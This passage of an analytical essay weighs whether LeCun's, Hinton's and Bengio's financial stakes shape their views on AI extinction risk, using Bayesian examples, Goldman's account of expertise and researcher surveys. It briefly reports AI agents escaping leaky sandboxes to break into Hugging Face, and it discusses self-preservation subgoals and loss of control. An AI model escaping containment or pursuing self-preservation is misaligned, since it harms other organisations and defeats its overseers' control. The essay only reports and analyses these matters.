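Writers who mention LeCun's employer are inconsistent in examining Hinton's and Bengio's interests. Kahn thought it "probably no coincidence" that Meta favoured open source. He also told readers that Andreessen's comparison was worth thinking about, although he found straw men in the essay, so he considered commercial motives on both sides of the licensing debate. But he introduced Hinton and Bengio only as LeCun's friends and fellow laureates, and did not mention that Hinton had worked for Google until the month before.

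The Associated Press did better. Its article named LeCun's employer, reported Hinton's departure from Google and noted that Bengio was the only one of the three who had not taken a job with a technology giant. It also mentioned that Hinton had invested in the AI company Cohere, whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said in the same article that the fear of an extinction-level event was "not a productive discourse to have". Gomez's criticism makes it hard to argue that Hinton was issuing warnings to promote his investments.

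Perfil's columnist was briefly even-handed, calling LeCun a competitor as well as a godfather of AI and then pointing to Anthropic's approaching share offering. Tegmark, by contrast, directed his remark about corporate lobbying at LeCun and listed three heads of AI companies among those who took the danger seriously. It would also be awkward for Tegmark to investigate Bengio's donors, because the institute he co-founded later became one of them.

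Critics can apply the same standard to everyone and still suspect some people more than others, because it matters which position a person's financial interests favor. While Hinton worked at Google, his salary and any shares gave him a reason to avoid alarming people about its products, so his Google years do not easily explain why he began to warn about AI. If he kept shares, he could benefit from strict rules if they protected Google from smaller competitors, but it is unclear whether he kept any.

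Bengio's donors are a closer match for LeCun's employer. Bengio would risk losing some donors if he said publicly that existential risk was negligible, much as LeCun would have been in trouble at Meta for saying publicly that open models were too dangerous to publish. Both men had university posts, so neither would necessarily have lost his income.

Bengio can answer that he was already warning of extinction in 2023, two years before he founded LawZero, so its donors cannot have given him the idea. Any earlier research grants would need a separate look. His answer is a good one, and it resembles LeCun's claim that he was a sceptic before Facebook hired him. But Bengio's 2023 warnings are on the public record, while LeCun's claim rests largely on his own memory. A critic who accepts the dates as a defence for Bengio should accept the same defence for LeCun if old lectures or papers support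 him.

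## What changed when LeCun left Meta for AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 he dismissed existential risk from AI at least as firmly as he had at Meta. This is only weak evidence against the idea that Meta's money produced his opinion, because he moved to another AI company and had already tied much of his reputation to being right.

### What each explanation predicts

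Meta could have influenced what LeCun said or what he believed. If he privately worried about extinction and kept quiet to protect his job, he should have spoken up soon after leaving, when the company could no longer punish him. Or the job might have shaped his sincere beliefs, because few people like to think that their employer is doing something dangerous. Any change would then probably come slowly, since people rarely abandon an opinion they have defended for years just because they change jobs.

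If LeCun's opinion on AI risk was his own, he should have held it before Facebook hired him in December 2013 and kept it after he left. If he instead tends to believe whatever suits his current company, he should by now be saying things that help AMI Labs, including some that Meta would not have welcomed.

### His statements from 2013 to 2026

| Date | Main employer | LeCun on the long-term danger of AI |
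|---|---|---|
| 2013, before December | NYU | Nothing on extinction; complains about hype |
| February 2014 | Facebook | Does not "really believe in the singularity" |
| Early 2016 | Facebook | An AI apocalypse is "extremely unlikely" |
| April 2017 | Facebook | Robots will not take over any time soon |
| 2019 | Facebook | People "dramatically overestimate" the threat |
| June 2023 | Meta | Losing control by accident is "preposterous" |
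| October 2024 | Meta | Fears of AI are "complete B.S." |
| October 2026 | AMI Labs | Not worried "at all"; a takeover is science fiction |

The first row is the weak point in the case for LeCun, because no remark of his about extinction from before December 2013 seems to have surfaced. The closest is a Google+ post about hype. *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (Marcus, 2014) quoted it on 1 January and described it as a few months old, so LeCun almost certainly wrote it before he took the job. He blamed hype for about four collapses of AI research in five decades, and wrote that researchers had often oversold their work "to impress potential investors or funding agencies". The post is about exaggerated promises, not danger, but it shows that he distrusted dramatic claims about AI, and suspected a financial motive behind them, while he was still a professor.

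He first discussed the distant future in an interview less than three months after Facebook hired him. Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, asked him about the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will at some point grow explosively. LeCun expected machines to rival humans eventually. But he argued that progress which looks exponential may really follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off. A standard sigmoid with ceiling *L* and midpoint *t₀* is

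*L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t₀*)))

Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve is almost equal to the exponential *L* e^(*k*(*t* − *t₀*)), so people in the early part cannot tell which curve they are on. LeCun added that futurists ignore the friction that slows real processes down, and that they "have an incentive to make bold predictions". His argument is a good one against a sudden explosion, but it does not show that AI is safe, because the curve could level off far above human intelligence.

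In the same interview, he compared AI research to driving fast through fog on what seems to be a highway but is really a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He said deep learning might hit such a wall too. Facebook had just hired him to work on deep learning, so he was not simply telling his new employer what it wanted to hear.

*Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a Facebook post, which LeCun marked as not entirely serious, where he said he had publicly dismissed the "AI Apocalypse" several times and that any risk of it was at least a few decades away. He wrote that it would take "many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. In 2017 he was still saying that researchers were decades from matching human intelligence, according to *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades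 Away* (Castellanos, 2017). In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years as head of Facebook's AI laboratory, he also said that society must regulate AI through broad public consensus.

The 2019 entry comes from a Scientific American article that LeCun co-wrote. In it he argued, as he still does, that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Fortune quoted the article in May 2023 and judged that his position had not changed in four years.

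These early statements show that LeCun dismissed existential risk at least seven years before Meta had its strongest reasons to welcome that view. Those reasons date from 2023, when Meta had released Llama and other companies were asking governments to license large models. Llama therefore cannot explain why he first took the position, though Facebook already used AI throughout its products in 2016 and had some reason to want the public to feel comfortable with it.

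LeCun's language became harsher, from "extremely unlikely" in 2016 to "preposterous" in 2023. The change could reflect Meta's larger stake, but it could equally reflect irritation, since by 2023 two of his closest colleagues and several company heads were warning of extinction, which gave him much more to argue against. He also began to attribute the warnings to the character of the people who made them, telling the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that many "doomers" held their view because they did not think people were fundamentally good.

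### After the departure

LeCun's language has not softened since he left Meta. In a May 2026 interview with Axios, quoted in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026), he said that a small proportion of high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. He advised people not to listen to chief executives, who "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell".

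On 1 October, LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with AI agents, and called OpenAI's sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain its agents, "leaky and horribly designed". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. An OpenAI safety researcher agreed that AI laboratories understood cybersecurity poorly but, unlike LeCun, named this as one of the main reasons why AI might cause "great harm to the world".

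The diagnosis also fits badly with what LeCun wrote in 2016. He thought then that a catastrophe was very unlikely because it would take a series of stupid mistakes by people with no regard for safety. Ten years later he accused a leading AI company of a design so bad that its agents got out and attacked another firm. He can reply that one such mistake is not a series, and that the agents were too limited to do worse. He made a similar point in Seoul on 12 October, saying that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity. According to iNews24, he said that a system with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and take over, because AI improves gradually and in many fields at once. At the same event he argued against slowing AI development.

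LeCun's most recent remarks date from 22 November. Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, developed with the company's model Claude. Nobody had checked the proof when Giella (2026) reported it the next day in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Elon Musk nevertheless declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied with his usual complaint that cars cannot fully drive themselves, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and called this a "rather strange kind of superintelligence". NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quoted some of the replies, including one person who pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers and another who noted that the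 17-year-old has had 17 years of training.

### Why the unchanged opinion proves little

LeCun has had a large stake in AI since December 2013. When he left Meta, he was already raising money for AMI Labs, and his share of it may be worth more than anything Meta paid him. He may also still have ties to Meta, since he was discussing the use of AMI Labs' technology in its smart glasses. A cleaner test of whether corporate ties affect his views on AI risk would require him to have no company.

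His reputation gives him another reason to keep his position. By 2025 he was probably the world's best-known sceptic about AI extinction, and he had advised the French president and signed open letters against regulation. If he now said Hinton and Bengio had been right, he would also be saying he had misled governments about a danger to everyone alive. That would be as embarrassing at AMI Labs as at Meta.

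A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these two problems weaken the test. Suppose someone begins by thinking it equally likely that LeCun's opinion is his own and that Meta's money produced it. If the opinion is his own, there might be a 90 per cent chance that he would still hold it a year after leaving. If Meta's money produced it, he might still have a 60 per cent chance of sticking to it, because of his new company and his reputation. Once he has stuck to it, the probability that it is his own becomes

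0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60

The evidence raises the estimate from 50 to 60 per cent. The two explanations give different probabilities that LeCun would say the same thing after leaving Meta. If he had retired to NYU with no public record to defend, the lower probability might have been 20 per cent instead of 60, and the same evidence would have raised the estimate to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 per cent. The result depends on the numbers chosen, but the test stays weak as long as both explanations make it likely that he would say the same thing.

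An expert can also be too consistent. AI improved enormously between 2016 and 2026, and LeCun might be expected to have changed his view at least somewhat. TIME wrote in 2023 that he believed the craze for LLMs was a misdirected fad that would soon hit a dead end. Three years later, people were arguing about whether a mathematician and an LLM had proved the Riemann hypothesis. LeCun says he meant a dead end on the way to humanlike intelligence, and the household robots he keeps asking for have indeed not arrived. But even if his opinion doesn't depend on his employer, that doesn't show that he adjusts it to the evidence.

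LeCun's past suggests he may simply be stubborn, which once served him very well. MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* describes how he and a few others kept working on neural networks through more than two decades of apathy and occasional rejection. Someone who was right against most of his field for that long might well trust his own judgement over a majority's, whoever pays him, and so be hard to persuade.

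### Which way AMI Labs' interest points

AMI Labs gains if investors believe that LLMs are limited. Since the funding round, LeCun's speeches have often discussed the limits of LLMs together with AMI Labs. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, he said that a child learns more from watching the world than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In Seoul, he criticised LLMs and presented AMI Labs' world models as a remedy to which Korean manufacturers could contribute (The Korea Times). His joke about self-driving cars also helped the company, because investors would have little reason to pay for another route to superintelligence if LLMs had already produced it.

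In his 2013 post, LeCun advised journalists to be "even more suspicious" of any start-up that claimed to base its software on the principles of the human brain. AMI Labs does not make that claim, but comparisons with how a child learns appeal to investors in much the same way.

However, LeCun held this opinion before he founded AMI Labs. He called LLMs an "off-ramp" in 2023, when Meta was spending heavily on them, and he had warned in 2014 that deep learning itself might hit a wall. He probably founded the company because he thought LLMs were limited, but it now gives him a strong reason not to change his mind.

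AMI Labs would gain if people thought LLMs were unsafe and world models were easy to control. LeCun had been arguing much the same since 2023, well before the company existed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he could have said that building agents on LLMs leads to such incidents and that the world needs a different kind of system.

He blamed the sandboxes instead. In Seoul he even said that developers could fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, a claim that helps OpenAI more than AMI Labs. These statements are some of the best evidence that LeCun does not simply repeat whatever suits his current company, because if he did, he would probably have emphasised the danger more.

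But fear of AI could also hurt AMI Labs. A frightened public may demand laws, which tend to burden young companies most, and lawmakers who want to prevent human extinction are unlikely to exempt a company that hopes to build machines as intelligent as people. LeCun told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "incredibly destructive for everybody", and AMI Labs belongs to the industry he was defending. His flat dismissal of the risk therefore has some commercial value, though a selective warning about LLMs might have had more.

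The effect of a slowdown law on AMI Labs would depend on which models it covered. Amodei had asked for slower development of the most advanced models, which AMI Labs does not make. A slowdown limited to the largest LLMs would probably help the company by giving it time to catch up with its competitors. LeCun opposed a slowdown anyway. He may have feared that the limits would spread to other kinds of AI, or simply thought the idea was wrong.

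LeCun could therefore warn about LLMs, or about criminals who misuse AI, without hurting AMI Labs. He could hardly say the same of world models, because the company is building them. Hinton's argument about subgoals applies most directly to systems that plan, which is what AMI Labs is trying to build. If LeCun came to agree with Hinton on this, he would have to tell the investors who had just given him more than $1 billion that they were funding the danger. His reassurances about world models therefore deserve more suspicion than his remarks about sandboxes.

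### Meta's retreat from open models

Meta's change of direction in 2025 is a second test, and in one respect a better one, because it happened while LeCun still worked there. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". A year later he announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo that said "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and, as the business news site Quartz pointed out, did not mention open source. According to The New York Times, Meta's executives had discussed investing less in Llama and perhaps using closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

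After leaving Meta, LeCun went on defending open models on social media, where he shared a post praising the "open release of Llama that changed the field". If he had defended them only because Meta wanted him to, he should have grown quieter about them once he left.

He did not risk much by doing so. Zuckerberg had only left something out of a memo, not announced a new policy, and praising Llama meant praising one of Meta's own products. LeCun does not seem to have criticised the omission in public. He also spoke favourably of his employer's new goal, superintelligence. When people on X pressed him about it, he replied that it had always been a long-term goal for him and his laboratory, "now more than ever". Quartz thought he was choosing his words carefully. He did not contradict himself, since he had already expected in 2014 that machines would rival humans, but "now more than ever" is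 surprisingly warm from a scientist who considered even cat-level intelligence "very far" away.

His behaviour after leaving is more convincing. Observer reported in June 2026 that Zuckerberg had signalled Meta might not publish all of its future superintelligence models. That same month, LeCun argued that "democracy is in big trouble" if a handful of companies in Silicon Valley or China build everyone's AI assistants, and that "open source has to exist". In November he accused Amodei of exaggerating danger to get open models outlawed, and called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism". NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that Amodei had said in July that Anthropic never advocated a ban.

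LeCun's support for open models has outlasted both his job at Meta and the company's firm commitment to them. He still has some financial reason for it, because free models make it cheaper to run the kind of start-up that his venture fund backs. But this was the position that matched Meta's most closely, so it was the most likely to change after he left if he had been speaking for the company. He has kept it, so he probably believes in openness sincerely. This is weaker evidence about his views on extinction risk, because someone who cares deeply about open models has reasons other than money to hope that they are not dangerous.

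Meta's public tone on danger has also begun to change. Less than a year after LeCun left, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta and was LeCun's last boss there, sounded more like Hinton than like LeCun. On the day of LeCun's posts in November, Wang warned on X that superintelligence was coming soon. He wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that improve themselves without limits, and that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) presents his warning alongside LeCun's mockery.

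If LeCun's opinion still depended on Meta's goodwill, one might expect him to have moved in the same direction. Wang's warning also shows that someone in a very senior post at Meta can speak of losing control in 2026, but not that LeCun could have done so in 2023, when Meta's reliance on open models would have made such a warning far more damaging. Wang's motives are also open to question, because he leads the division that is supposed to build superintelligence and so has an interest in predicting that it is near.

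### Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton also left a large AI company, Google, and began warning the public about extinction as he left. His departure does not show that Google had been keeping him from voicing a long-held belief, because he says he changed his mind in early 2023, while he was still at Google, and he left shortly afterwards. Around the time he left, he told MIT Technology Review, in remarks that Fortune quoted, that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people.

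Hinton's case does show that someone can come to fear AI while working for an AI company. Hinton also said that he left so that he could speak freely, so he evidently expected the job to affect what he could say. LeCun has had the same freedom since the end of 2025. Within weeks he used it to say that Meta had fudged its test results, but he has not revealed any fear of extinction, and it now seems very unlikely that he ever had one. It is much harder to tell from this comparison whether twelve years at Meta had shaped what he sincerely believed.

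Hinton had less to lose by speaking, because he did not go on to run an AI company whose investors might object. Changing his mind was still painful, because it meant accepting that his life's work might do great harm. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it if he had not. Bengio told the BBC that he felt "lost". Both men had devoted as much of their lives to deep learning as LeCun had, so reputation alone does not make such a change impossible. But LeCun, unlike them, has made himself known for ridiculing the fear of AI, so he would have far more to take back.

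Another explanation for the difference has nothing to do with employers. Hinton changed his mind because he found LLMs far more intelligent than he had expected. LeCun was not impressed by the same systems, so he had no reason to become alarmed in 2023, whether he worked for Meta, Google or only NYU.

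## How much a stake should count against an expert's opinion

LeCun's pay, Bengio's donors and Hinton's investments have no effect on whether people could lose control of AI. But most people who wonder whether AI is dangerous have to take an expert's word for part of the answer, so they can't fully follow the advice, which some people give, to ignore such stakes and judge only the arguments. That advice is good for anyone able to follow it.

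### Judging an argument and trusting a person

The strength of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Rejecting LeCun's claim that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate because Meta paid him would be an ad hominem fallacy, the mistake of answering the person instead of the argument. Ignoring stakes is also practical, because nearly everyone who knows a lot about AI works for a company, a university that wants grants or a charity that needs donors. A public that listened only to people without a stake would hear from hardly any experts.

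A layperson often cannot judge an expert's argument. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) distinguishes exoteric statements, which outsiders can check, from esoteric ones, which only specialists can. Anyone can find out whether driverless taxis carry passengers, but only specialists can assess whether a planning system would stay within its guardrails or develop dangerous subgoals. A layperson who accepts LeCun's or Hinton's answer on such a point is trusting the man, even if the rest of his argument is easy to follow.

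An expert can also mislead people by leaving things out. LeCun's comparison of AI with jet aircraft is easier to accept if nobody mentions the regulators who certify the engines. Outsiders rarely notice a missing argument, but knowing what an expert stands to gain gives them some idea where to look.

Other experts, such as Hinton and Bengio, can assess LeCun's technical claims for themselves, so they have much less need than laypeople to ask who paid him.

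### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of their expertise, including degrees and other credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for policy makers, recommends asking nearly the same five questions.

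Goldman thinks a layperson can learn something from a debate without following all of it. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Neither side clearly wins by this measure. LeCun has not really answered the fear of a machine that is indifferent to people, but Hinton has not shown how he arrives at his estimate of 10 to 20 per cent. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth replies may only reflect debating skill, so LeCun's talent for mockery should count for little.

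The three men have similar credentials. They share the Turing Award, and although Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, he won both for work on neural networks, not for predicting what AI will do to humanity.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence, because laypeople can eventually check some claims that only experts can assess now. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. All three laureates were right about neural networks when most of their field was not. Their later records are mixed. LeCun seems to have underestimated LLMs, though household robots still haven't arrived, as he expected. Hinton says he suddenly changed his mind in 2023 about whether AI would become more intelligent than people, so by his own account his earlier judgement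 was wrong. None of these predictions was about losing control of AI, and if that happens, it will be too late to give more weight to the people who predicted it.

LeCun himself appealed to agreement among experts in 2023, saying that the vast majority of AI scientists and engineers were on his side. A large recent survey gives him little support. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports answers collected in late 2024 from people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and 51 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more. Most of them evidently thought a catastrophe unlikely, but about half could hardly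 call the idea preposterous. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited had replied.

People on the other side overstate the numbers too. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of existential risk, described the median as roughly a 10 per cent chance "that this technology kills us all", but the question also covered outcomes in which people survive and permanently lose power. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their chief concern, though a risk can be worth taking seriously without being a researcher's main worry. The study is apparently the University College London survey which, according to Ananya Karanam, asked the open question "What worries you most about AI?"

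Goldman gives reasons not to simply count how many experts hold each view. A guru and a thousand slavish followers provide only one opinion between them. Experts may also have given a question little thought. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue similar subgoals, such as self-preservation, and it is close to Hinton's main argument. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, so their lack of worry is weak evidence that the ideas are wrong. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and the safety researchers in the survey knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

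Goldman's rule about interests comes from common sense. If a layperson has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the other is, and nothing else to go on, they should trust the other expert more. He adds that an interest can distort a sincere opinion, and that a whole field may exaggerate its findings to attract money. This could apply to AI safety research, which needs donors, and to the AI industry, which needs investors.

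People who warn about AI use this kind of evidence to support their own case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues for taking a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk seriously because leading experts signed it, "many independent of industry". By that reasoning, a reassurance is less credible when it comes from someone who works for industry. But an expert can be independent of industry and still depend on donors who fund work on extinction risk.

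*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and his successors, agrees that a layperson has little hope of settling a technical question directly, but doubts that assessing the experts instead will reliably lead to a better-justified opinion. That is a reason to be tentative about any conclusion about the three laureates, and a reason not to treat LeCun's employer as a shortcut to the answer.

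### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to show how much a stake could matter. Suppose a layperson starts by thinking it 50 per cent likely that LeCun's dismissal of existential risk is right. A disinterested expert, meaning one with no stake in the answer, would dismiss the risk with probability 0.8 if the dismissal is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. Once that expert has dismissed it, the probability that the dismissal is right becomes

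0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80

An expert with a stake in dismissing the risk is more likely to do so either way, say with probability 0.9 if the dismissal is right and 0.6 if it is wrong. The same calculation gives

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60

The expert with a stake still moves the layperson from 50 to 60 per cent, while a disinterested one would move them to 80. A stake makes a dismissal less convincing, but it does not make the dismissal evidence that the risk is real. Someone who becomes more afraid of AI because a Meta executive said it was safe has made a mistake, unless they had expected him to say so more firmly.

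An expert who speaks against his interest is much more convincing than one who speaks for it. In this example, the expert with a stake in dismissing the risk would warn of it with probability 0.1 if the dismissal is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. His warning would cut the probability that the dismissal is right from 50 to 20 per cent, exactly as much as a disinterested expert's warning would.

Some employees of AI companies warn of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives a figure of at least 10 per cent in interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. It is disputed whether these warnings go against their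 employers' interests, since LeCun says that fear helps Anthropic win favourable rules. When marketing came up, Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged suspicion of her own views because the company pays her.

The disinterested expert in the example may be less reliable than assumed. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as everyone else, and that their judgements under uncertainty may be little better than chance. If the disinterested expert's probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, his dismissal would raise the estimate only to 60 per cent, the same as a dismissal from a good judge with a stake.

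### Whether opposed stakes cancel out

It is tempting to say that since LeCun has a company and Bengio has donors, their stakes cancel out and everyone can forget about them. The example can test this claim. After the interested expert's dismissal, the layperson is at 60 per cent. Suppose a warner then speaks who has an equally strong stake in warning, and who would warn with probability 0.9 if the risk is real and 0.6 if it is not. The probability that the dismissal is right becomes

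(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.50

The two opinions cancel out, and the layperson is back at the start. A disinterested warner, who would warn with probability 0.8 if the risk is real and 0.2 if it is not, has a much larger effect:

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

So both sides must have stakes that distort their opinions about equally, and the three laureates probably do not. LeCun's holding in AMI Labs may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio's nonprofit cannot make him rich in that way, and Hinton's known investments give him more reason to reassure people than to alarm them. Still, Bengio and Hinton are not wholly disinterested, because both now have reputations as people who warn about AI. If LeCun's discount is about right, the answer after one warning should lie between 27 and 50 per cent.

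Even equal stakes are worth knowing about when one side has more experts. The table gives the probability that the dismissal is right, starting from 50 per cent.

| Opinions heard | Nobody has a stake | Everyone has an equal stake |
|---|---|---|
| One dismissal | 80% | 60% |
| One dismissal and one warning | 50% | 50% |
| One dismissal and two warnings | 20% | 40% |

With two warners against one sceptic, as among the laureates, stakes on both sides should keep the layperson much closer to 50 per cent.

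These calculations assume that the experts' opinions are independent. More exactly, once it is settled whether the risk is real, knowing one expert's opinion should make no difference to what the others are likely to think. Goldman shows what happens when this fails. If *X* and *Y* stand for two experts' each believing a claim *H*, the strength of their combined evidence is

P(*X* and *Y* | *H*) / P(*X* and *Y* | not *H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)]

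Here P(*X* | *H*) is the probability that the first expert believes the claim if it is true. If the second expert is equally likely to follow the first whether the claim is true or false, the last fraction equals 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence. This holds whether he follows the first expert every time or only 40 per cent of the time.

Hinton and Bengio disagreed about a pause in 2023, so neither blindly follows the other. But they have been colleagues for decades, began warning the public within months of each other and have signed joint proposals. Each probably worries partly because the other does. Suppose Bengio would join Hinton's warning with probability 0.9 if the risk is real and 0.6 if it is not. Two otherwise disinterested warnings would then lower the layperson's probability that the risk is not real from 60 per cent to 20 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent if the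 warnings were independent.

LeCun's opinion may not be independent of Hinton's and Bengio's either. He trained under Hinton and shares Hinton's belief that machines will one day match people, so both men could be wrong about that for the same reasons.

Large language models (LLMs) draw no salary, but they learn from what people have written, and the companies that train them have a great deal at stake. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 LLMs from 33 developers about this risk. The models' agreement with the median researcher could come largely from repeating views in the text they learned from.

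### Evidence from drug research

The best evidence that stakes change experts' conclusions comes from medicine, because many drug studies funded by companies can be compared with similar ones funded by others. Goldman cites a 1999 review of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies.

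That was a single comparison. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Two assessors selected the papers and extracted the data, and the reviewers pooled the results where they could.

Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 industry studies would. The effect is real but moderate, and much smaller than in the 1999 comparison.

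The reviewers did not find that the industry studies had worse methods on the usual checks. These studies were more likely to have adequate blinding, which keeps people from knowing who receives which treatment, but their conclusions agreed with their own results less often than in other studies. This is evidence against the view that people should look only at the arguments. Trained assessors could not find the source of the bias by examining the methods, so a layperson reading about AI is unlikely to do better.

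Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate in quality for efficacy results and low for conclusions. The finding on harms was too uncertain to be useful, because it rested on four papers and its confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93. The searches ended in 2015. The reviewers attributed the pattern to industry bias, but companies may also choose to test products that are more likely to work.

The review offers a rough check on the invented numbers. Averaged over the two possibilities, the disinterested expert dismisses the risk half the time and the expert with a stake three-quarters of the time, a ratio of 1.5, which is somewhat larger than Cochrane's 1.34. If the ratio were 1.34, and the expert with a stake still dismissed the risk with probability 0.9 when dismissal was right, he would dismiss it with probability 0.44 when dismissal was wrong. His dismissal would then raise the estimate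 that he is right from 50 to about 67 per cent, rather than to 60.

However, drug studies are only a loose guide to opinions about extinction. A trial has patients, measurements and usually a plan written in advance, all of which limit how much a sponsor can bias the result. A forecast about superintelligence has none of these, so a stake could influence it more. But LeCun has publicly risked his reputation on his opinion, which may make him more careful than a researcher reporting an obscure trial.

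### Surveys of industry and academic researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts, the largest survey known to have compared industry and academic respondents. Both groups gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for human extinction from AI. If working for a company made researchers dismiss extreme risks, the industry estimate should have been lower. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9 per cent, so how much they had thought about it seems to have mattered more than where they worked.

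Industry respondents were also slightly more hopeful than academics when AI Impacts asked how good or bad it would be for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median probability for an "extremely good" outcome was 12.75 per cent, against 10 per cent among academics. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 per cent in both groups. Company researchers may therefore see more benefit in AI without seeing less danger.

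Some researchers also suspect that the money AI Impacts has received from effective altruists influenced how it framed the survey's questions about existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Slanted questions could have raised every estimate, but they would not easily explain why the two groups gave the same estimate.

Field's survey is more recent but much smaller. Industry respondents averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27 on the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Only about 16 per cent of the 111 respondents, at most about 18 people, worked in industry, so the 0.3-point gap could easily be chance. The industry group was also slightly less inclined than the academics to think that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, or that safety work wasted time.

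AI safety researchers averaged only 1.57 on the same statement about overstated risks. Their jobs give them a stake in the danger being real, but people who already feared AI were also more likely to choose those jobs. Similarly, LeCun's opinions may have led him to Meta instead of the other way round.

None of the main surveys published in 2026 seems to have compared industry with academia on extreme risk. The published summaries of the AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers give only overall figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, and they judged 18 more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The abstract does not divide the experts by employer, and its examples of a catastrophe, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, fall far short of extinction. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes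 an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, in which more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or more. The article does not give separate figures for industry and academia.

### Why averages do not settle LeCun's case

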